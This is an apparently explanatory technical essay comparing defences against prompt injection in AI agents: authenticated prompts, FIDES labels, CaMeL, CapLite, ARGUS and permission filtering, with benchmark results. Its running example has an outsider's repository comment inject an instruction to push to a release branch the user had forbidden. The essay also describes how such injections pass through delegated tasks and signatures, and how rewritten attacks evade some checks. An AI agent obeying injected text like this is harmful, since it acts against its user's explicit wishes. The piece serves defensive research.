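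Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a less demanding approach. Because delegated tasks "look fully authorized" inside a subagent, a classifier checks each task when the agent delegates it, while it is still recognisable as the agent's choice. A second check reviews the subagent's actions before its results return. The system doesn't have to carry a label through the subagent's work, but it relies on the classifier to recognise the problem. If it misses a bad task at delegation, the subagent receives a task that appears to come from the user.

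### A separate role for delegated text

Model developers could add a role for instructions from another agent, ranked between user messages and tool results. A subagent could then carry out its task but give priority to the user's own words. This would resolve the conflict over the release branch if the harness passed on both the user's messages and the other agent's instructions.

The main drawback is that developers would have to train models on the new role and harnesses would have to adopt it. Until then, a harness could use ranked text tags like those of Zhang and colleagues, but the models they tested often failed to follow the ranking. Sending the task as a tool result would need no new role, but it could make subagents refuse useful work, much as the model with defensive training ignored guidance from its tools.

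A separate role would also show only that an agent wrote the task, not that the diagnosis and the instruction to push came from a stranger. If the user had not mentioned the release branch, the subagent would see no conflict and might still push. The role therefore works best with a record of where each part of the task came from.

### Authenticated prompts and context

A record of provenance is useful only if an attacker cannot alter it. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, protect it with cryptography. Each *authenticated prompt* contains

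P = (text, id, parent, policy, σ)

σ = Sign(H(text ‖ id ‖ parent ‖ policy ‖ metadata), K_agent)

Here ‖ joins pieces of data. H is a *hash function*, which turns data of any length into a short value that changes if the data changes. The agent signs this value with its private key, K_agent, and others can check the signature σ with the matching public key. The parent is the prompt from which the agent derived this one. Each derived prompt also carries the user's original request, called the root.

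A prompt's policy lists what the prompt may be used for. When an agent derives a new prompt, the system combines the parent prompt's policy with those of the tool and the organisation, keeping only what all of them allow. A chain of delegations can therefore add restrictions but never remove them.

*Authenticated context* protects the history of a session with a *hash chain*:

Hₙ₊₁ = SHA256(Hₙ ‖ σ_invocation ‖ result)

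SHA256 is a standard hash function, and σ_invocation is the signature on the request that produced the result. Each value depends on the one before, so if someone edits an old tool result, the recalculated chain won't match the recorded one. Sequence numbers stop an attacker from reusing an old request.

These methods prove which key signed a prompt, which earlier prompt it lists as its parent, and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whose ideas it contains. In the repository example, the hash chain would record the stranger's comment as a genuine tool result. The main agent would then write the task, including the push, and sign it with its own key. The signature would be valid, and the task would list the user's request as its root, even though the push was the stranger's idea.

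A language model does not verify signatures as it reads, so a signature in its context is just more text and does not make the model take the text's origin into account. Rajagopalan and Rao therefore verify the signature in code before each tool call. This code will block the push, whatever the subagent decides, if the system has recorded the user's ban as part of the root's policy. But the signed request can pass if the ban appears only in the conversation.

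Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that their method does not verify intent or prevent the misuse of legitimate permissions, and they call the need to write policies its biggest limitation. They add an optional check in which a model compares each operation with the user's original request. This check might detect that the push contradicts the ban, but it again depends on a model's judgement.

Scheduled jobs could need special treatment because they deliberately reuse an old prompt, and the system rejects a prompt from one session if an attacker reuses it in another. The harness would have to issue a fresh signature for each run. That signature would show only that the harness approved the run, not that the user wrote or wanted the job.

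Rajagopalan works at MACAW Security, and the implementation builds on the MACAW platform, so he has a commercial interest in the approach. He and Rao, who works at ROOST.tools, report that the approach detected 100% of representative attacks in six categories with no false positives. They are withholding the full evaluation until a conference or journal accepts the paper, so outsiders cannot yet check that result.

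### Asking the user

OpenAI wants its models to ask before a consequential action when the origin of an instruction is unclear. But when a subagent receives the push in a user message, the origin seems clear. The harness would have to trigger the question, ideally while it builds the subagent's context and can still trace the push to the comment.

Frequent permission prompts become less useful because people stop reading them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In a study for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary prompts, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

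Anthropic published these figures to support replacing such prompts with its own automatic checks. The testers also worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, although they knew someone was evaluating them. Even so, the decline over a session suggests that asking about every command would not protect the release branch well.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The difference suggests that they consider larger decisions more carefully, though they may often reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. A harness could therefore ask the user for approval once, when a delegated task goes beyond their request, and include the source of the addition: "A comment by someone outside the project suggests pushing to the release branch." For a scheduled job,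 it would have to ask when the agent creates the job, since the user may be away when the job runs.

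## FIDES: trust labels enforced by code outside the model

In FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), the harness keeps trust labels outside the model and checks them before each action, so it can stop a harmful action even when an injection has led the model to attempt it. FIDES uses *information-flow control*, a computer security technique that attaches labels to data, passes them on to anything derived from the data, and checks them before sensitive operations. Costa, Köpf and colleagues developed the system at Microsoft and describe it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). Microsoft has since added a version to its Agent Framework, a software kit for building agents.

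### Two labels and one combining rule

FIDES gives every piece of data two labels. The *integrity* label is "untrusted" if an outsider could have written or changed the data, and "trusted" otherwise. The *confidentiality* label records who may see the data. The simplest version has two levels, public and secret, while Microsoft's release has three: public, private, and a top level for credentials and personal data.

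When data *z* comes from *x* and *y*, its label is

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

The *join*, written ⊔, takes the more restrictive value of each label. Combining trusted and untrusted text gives an untrusted result, and combining public and private text gives a private one. A confidentiality label can also be a list of permitted readers, and then the join keeps only the people on both lists. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

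FIDES labels a model's output with the join of all the labels in the model's context, because anything in the context could have influenced that output. A single untrusted sentence therefore makes all of the model's later output untrusted, even if the sentence had no influence on it.

Before a tool runs, the harness can apply two checks. For a consequential action, such as a payment, the choice of tool and all of its arguments must be trusted:

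integrity of (ℓ_f ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ) = trusted

Here ℓ_f is the label of the choice of tool and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the labels of the arguments. A looser version checks only the arguments that matter most, such as the recipient of a message. For a tool that sends data out, everyone who would receive the data must be allowed to read it:

R ⊆ S

R is the set of recipients and S the set of permitted readers. The second check limits what an injection can leak but does not prevent injection. It covers only the data itself, so an observer might still infer something from which tools the agent calls. FIDES allows this because a stricter rule would block too many ordinary actions.

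In Microsoft's release, developers assign the initial label to each tool's output and state which contexts a sensitive tool accepts. If they forget to label a tool, the system treats its output as untrusted and public. Microsoft describes this default as failing closed, which is true for integrity but not for confidentiality, because a forgotten label on a tool that returns passwords would let the agent publish them.

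### Keeping untrusted text out of the context

If every tool result entered the context, a single comment from a stranger would be enough to block most of the agent's possible next actions. FIDES therefore stores a result in a *variable* whenever adding it would make the context's label more restrictive, and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, and the harness fills in the content when the tool runs. For example, an agent can forward three emails to a colleague without its model reading them.

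Often the model needs information from the text. It can either open the variable, which makes the context untrusted from then on, or query a *quarantined model* about the variable's contents. The quarantined model is a separate model that reads the variable but has no tools, so an injected instruction can affect only its answer. FIDES stores this answer in a new variable, which is also untrusted.

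The main model can limit the quarantined model's answer to a restricted form, such as yes or no, or one item from a list. The software then prevents the quarantined model from producing anything else. A yes or no carries one bit of information and a choice among eight files carries three bits, which leaves no room for an instruction. FIDES records the form as part of the label, so a policy can accept an untrusted "yes" but reject an untrusted paragraph. An attacker can still cause a wrong answer, but only one that the form allows.

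### The release branch with labels

In the repository example, suppose that the repository is public and that the push tool refuses to run in an untrusted context. The outcome depends on where the harness puts the stranger's comment:

| Step | Comment in the context | Comment in a variable |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request arrives | Context is trusted and public | Context is trusted and public |
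| The agent fetches the comment, which is untrusted and public | Context becomes untrusted | Context stays trusted; the model sees a name |
| The agent uses the diagnosis | The model reads it directly | The quarantined model picks the likely faulty file from a list of eight |
| The model proposes a push to the release branch | Harness refuses, or asks the user | Labels permit it if the policy accepts a choice from a list |

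In the middle column, the harness stops the push however convincing the comment was. In the right-hand column, nothing prompts the model to propose the push because it never read the stranger's request. If it proposed one by mistake, however, the labels would not stop it. They record who may have influenced an action, and untrusted people influenced this one only through the choice of a file. The harness therefore needs a separate rule to enforce the user's ban by refusing every push to that branch until she lifts it.

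The test log is harder to handle because some of its text comes from outside libraries. A strict harness would treat the log as untrusted, and the context would lose its trusted label as soon as the model read it. In Microsoft's example, an agent that sorts GitHub issues, the tool for writing files cannot run in an untrusted context. A coding agent with that rule could not save its fix without asking the user. A workable policy would let the agent edit files and push to a separate branch in an untrusted context, and restrict only actions that are hard to undo. Someone would still have to review the fix, because a false diagnosis could have shaped it.

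Labels also have to be specific enough to separate trusted from untrusted text within a tool result. Microsoft's example gives an issue's title, text and author a single label, so the agent could not follow the maintainer's steps while distrusting the stranger's. The software does allow a separate label for each item in a result, so a harness could label every comment according to the author in the hosting site's records. A stranger's imitation of a maintainer's comment would then stay untrusted, because the harness would label it before any model interpreted it.

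### How FIDES did on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues ran GPT-4o on AgentDojo against attacks that name the agent's tools. They counted 152 successful injections against a plain agent, 21 against FIDES without its checks, and none against FIDES with them. Variables alone therefore stopped most attacks, but the guarantee comes from the checks.

"None" means no attack broke the policy. The researchers reviewed AgentDojo's verdicts by hand and discounted some cases, such as those where the policy allowed the action the attacker wanted. They also labelled a field untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so their labels necessarily covered every attack in the benchmark. But a developer has to label tools without knowing where attacks will come from.

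The table gives the percentage of tasks GPT-4o completed when there was no attack.

| Tasks | Plain agent, no checks | Plain agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed 50% of the tasks, compared with 42% for the plain agent with checks and 84% for the plain agent without them. FIDES lost some tasks because the model mixed up variables or opened them needlessly. Switching to OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised the travel result from 41% to 68%. With no checks, FIDES on o1 completed only 6.3% fewer tasks than a plain agent on o1. Each question to the quarantined model adds a call, but the researchers did not measure this overhead.

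### Fewer questions for the user

The comparison with an unprotected agent is a little unfair to FIDES, because many real agents ask a person before any consequential action. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, therefore count approvals as well. Their measure is

TCR@k = tasks completed with at most *k* approvals / all tasks

The baseline agent asks before every consequential action, while agents with labels ask only when an action fails a check. The researchers also tested a new version of FIDES, called PRUDENTIA, that tells the model about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. These are the AgentDojo results for o3-mini:

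| Agent | Completed without any approval, % | Approvals needed in all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 24.3 | 48.2 |
| Plain with labels | 35.5 | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1 | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1 | about 17 |

On o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 versus 36.8) and completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% versus 75.7%). On the web benchmark WASP, PRUDENTIA stopped every attack and needed no approvals, but the tasks there, posting a comment or voting for a post, don't require reading untrusted text.

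PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to *endorse* a text, which marks it as trusted. If an email lists ten things to do, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But the endorsement covers everything in the email, including any injection the user missed. With separate approvals, she would still have a chance to stop the bad action. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people would reject actions caused by an injection. Anthropic's finding that most testers approved a clearly dangerous command makes that doubtful, although people might read each question more carefully if there were fewer of them.

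After a refusal in *APPA* (2026), code works out which missing step or approval would make the action permissible, so the model does not have to guess.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), separates planning from reading more strictly. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a complete program before the agent reads any outside text. An interpreter runs the program, tracks the origin of each value, and checks policies before tool calls. A quarantined model extracts information from untrusted text, but the planning model never receives that information.

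*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of protection. CaMeL's design guarantees *control-flow integrity*, which means that outsiders cannot change which actions the program contains or the conditions under which they run. *Data-flow security* means that outsiders cannot corrupt the values the program uses, and it depends on the policies. If a program sends a report to an address it finds in an email, an injection cannot add a second message, but without a suitable policy it could change the address. False information can also cause the program to take the wrong branch among those it already contains.

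Fixing the program in advance suits tasks with predictable steps. To repair an unknown bug, the planning model would have to foresee what the test log might show. Foerster and colleagues faced a similar problem when they adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. Their agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks.

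If a program fails to run, the planning model must repair it, and the error message may contain untrusted text. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), this repair loop is outside the interpreter's checks, so each new attempt starts out as trusted. CaMeL censors the messages to reduce the risk, but without a formal guarantee.

### Later tests of CaMeL

In independent tests, CaMeL stops nearly all attacks but completes far fewer tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack. *AgentSys* (2026) reports almost the same result for GPT-4o-mini. In *AutoDojo*'s tests with rewritten injections, CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced task success the most on four of five models. Rewording an injection does not help against CaMeL as long as the policies are correct, because the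 interpreter tracks where values come from, not their wording.

In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran CaMeL's released code on 15 open-weight models, most of them small. Of 13,935 attacks, 20 succeeded, 17 of them on one model. CaMeL completed 24.9% of tasks on average, compared with 59.4% for an undefended agent, and used 93,700 tokens per run instead of 28,000. On 8 of the 15 models, more than 15% of the programs still would not run after up to ten rounds of repair. Larger models might do better, since Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL mainly for them. Xu and colleagues were also testing a competitor to their own system.

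Broken programs are only one cause of the lost tasks. *CaMeLoT* (2026) compares CaMeL with a system that checks such programs before they run. On AgentDojo, 22 of the 97 tasks failed under both systems because the program did not do what the user wanted. Policies also reduce success. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, turning them on halved CaMeL's success rate on the banking tasks to 37.5%, but turning them off let some injections through.

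| | FIDES | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of actions | One at a time, after each tool result | All in one program, before any tool result |
| Successful attacks on AgentDojo | None | None, or 0.14% with mostly small models |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 50% with GPT-4o | 25 to 30% in later tests |
| Cost | More model calls; not measured | 3.3 times the tokens of an undefended agent |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the models and attacks differed, and the FIDES results come from its developers.

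Neither system protects against everything in the context. According to Qu and colleagues, CaMeL fully protects against injected instructions and forbidden data flows, but not against malicious tools or text that merely biases the model's judgement. FIDES also assumes that tools and their descriptions are trustworthy, which is risky when users install add-ons from strangers. Qu and colleagues cite a campaign that planted over 1,000 malicious skills in the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent.

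When a main agent delegates to a subagent and each runs CaMeL separately, the main agent can write an untrusted value into the subagent's instructions, where the value loses its label. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) prevents this by passing such values separately from the instructions, with their provenance attached.

Policies are also harder to write for coding agents that use a command line. A developer can attach a policy to a tool called "send payment" because its purpose is obvious, but a single command-line tool can run a test, delete a folder or push to a branch. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL's approach to command-line agents and found no clear drop in successful attacks. The result applies only to that adaptation, but it suggests that the near-zero attack success rates on AgentDojo may not carry over to coding agents.

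### Who writes the policy

Enforcing a rule reliably in code does not help if the rule is wrong. Several defences have the agent's own model write the rules for each task. Progent, for example, has it write a policy on which tool calls to permit. In tests by Xu and colleagues, these policies let through 676 attacks across 14 of the 15 models and also blocked useful actions. Within the two model families they compared, larger models let more attacks through.

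Their own system, CapLite, derives the policy from the tool descriptions by fixed rules. Before reading any tool result, a model lists the actions that will change something. The harness then performs such an action only if every recipient, amount and other critical value appears word for word in the user's request. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, and CapLite used fewer tokens than an undefended agent. It completed 28.1% of the tasks, slightly more than CaMeL but less than half as many as the undefended agent.

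### When outside text has to decide the action

CapLite's rule illustrates the main objection to all of these systems. If a user says "pay my latest electricity bill", the agent must take the amount and the account from the bill, which an outsider wrote, because her request contains neither. CapLite can only prompt her to confirm them.

CaMeL can plan for this request because the steps are known: find the bill, extract the amount and the account, and pay. The policy then determines whether the payment may use values from an untrusted document. "Do what Alice asked in her email" is harder because the steps are in the email. Foerster and colleagues point out that CaMeL and FIDES both have fundamental difficulties with such tasks. FIDES can open the email, but then it has to ask the user before any consequential action.

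How much this matters depends on the task. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks and found that outside data determined the agent's actions or its answer in 5% of the office tasks, 10% of the travel tasks, and about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks. FIDES failed many of the banking tasks by design, because the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. In *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, every defended agent based on GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks than the undefended one, although most of the same defences had done well on AgentDojo.

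### ARGUS: checking the evidence for an action

Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, allow outside text to determine an action if legitimate evidence supports it. Their system records every text the agent reads and every action it takes in a graph, with links that show what led to what. It works in four steps:

1. At the start, a model derives three limits from the user's request, such as "pay only the electricity bill".
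2. When the agent reads something, a model divides the text into passages and marks each as benign or anomalous. An unsupported claim that company policy requires an extra fee would be anomalous.
3. When the agent proposes an action that changes something, a model traces each value in it back to the passages it came from.
4. If a value rests on an anomalous passage, a model checks whether the benign passages alone would justify it. A further check compares the whole action with the three limits.

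If a check fails, ARGUS blocks the action and gives the agent a hint about what to verify. ARGUS leaves anomalous passages in the context because many are harmless and the agent may need them for other purposes.

The researchers tested ARGUS on their own benchmark, AgentLure, in which the user's request always leaves something unspecified and the injection fits the surrounding text. It has 40 tasks, each with eight kinds of attack, for 320 cases. The table shows results for agents based on GPT-4o-mini, as percentages except in the last column.

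| Defence | Attack success | Task success, no attack | Task success under attack | Tokens, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 92.5 | 38.4 | 1.00 |
| Tool filter: only tools the request seems to need | 8.8 | 65.0 | 35.3 | 0.81 |
| DRIFT: actions checked against a plan made from the request | 8.1 | 80.0 | 35.0 | 2.88 |
| MELON: a second, masked run compared with the first | 1.6 | 65.0 | 10.9 | 1.27 |
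| ARGUS | 3.8 | 87.5 | 34.1 | 1.24 |

The tool filter relies only on the user's request, so it can't stop an attack that uses a tool the request needs. When the user wants to pay a bill, for example, the filter allows the payment tool, which the attacker then uses.

ARGUS has the best balance in the table, but the evidence is limited. With 40 tasks, the difference between 92.5% and 87.5% is two tasks. Under attack, the agent with ARGUS completed slightly fewer tasks than the undefended one, so the user's task often went unfinished even when ARGUS blocked the attacker's action. The comparison also leaves out FIDES and CaMeL.

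Most importantly, language models perform all of the checks, so ARGUS offers no guarantee. A benign mark means a model found the passage consistent with the rest of the evidence, not that a trusted person wrote it. In one test, four people who had full details of the system rewrote the attacks. The success rate rose only from 3.8% to 5.9%, but for attacks passed between agents it rose from 2.5% to 15%. Each rewritten attack was tried only once, whereas a real attacker could keep revising.

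In the repository example, ARGUS would probably mark the stranger's request to push as anomalous, and the push would also violate the limits drawn from the user's request. The agent could still act on the diagnosis if the log supported it. This is closer to what the user wants than a rule that blocks every edit after the agent has read the comment, but it depends on a model's judgement of whether the log supports the diagnosis. A harness could use fixed rules for pushes and payments, and ARGUS's checks for actions that are easy to undo.

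### Filtering by the user's permissions

Confidential text needs to be checked earlier, when it is retrieved. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They recommend that the harness search with its user's permissions and remove anything those permissions don't cover before it builds the context. If the user cannot open a record in the company's ordinary software, the agent should not receive it either.

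Filtering first avoids two problems with loading the record and telling the model not to reveal it. The instruction fails as soon as someone persuades the model to reveal the record. FIDES could block the disclosure later, but the context would already be private, so the harness would also refuse harmless public replies.

If an agent answers questions under public issues, the harness has to search with the permissions of the stranger who asked, even though the agent runs on the maintainer's account. If several people will read the answer, the harness should retrieve only what all of them may see, which is also FIDES's rule for combining lists of readers.

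Permission filtering does little to stop injection. Anyone may read the stranger's comment on a public issue, so the comment passes the filter. Rittenhouse and Johnson therefore also recommend that the harness refuse any tool call that a rule doesn't explicitly permit, and they consider this the most important measure for agents.

### Which agents use such enforcement

Microsoft's Agent Framework offers information-flow labels through FIDES, but their use is probably still limited. FIDES is experimental and available only in Python, and developers must switch it on and label their own tools. They can first run it without blocking anything, to see which actions it would have refused. Microsoft notes that once untrusted text enters the context, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer removes the text, and that the approval prompts give users little explanation.

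Released agents mostly rely on controls other than trust labels. According to Kolluri and colleagues, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Computer Use and GitHub Copilot ask a person to confirm consequential actions. Copilot's chat in Visual Studio Code, for example, runs read-only tools without asking and requests approval for the rest. Code enforces this rule too, but the rule depends only on the kind of action, not on whose text led to it. Claude Code's automatic mode replaces many confirmation requests with a classifier, so those decisions again depend on a model's judgement.

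A maintainer who uses one of these agents can protect her release branch without waiting for labels. If she gives the agent an account that has no permission to push to that branch, the hosting site will reject the agent's pushes there, whatever the context contains.
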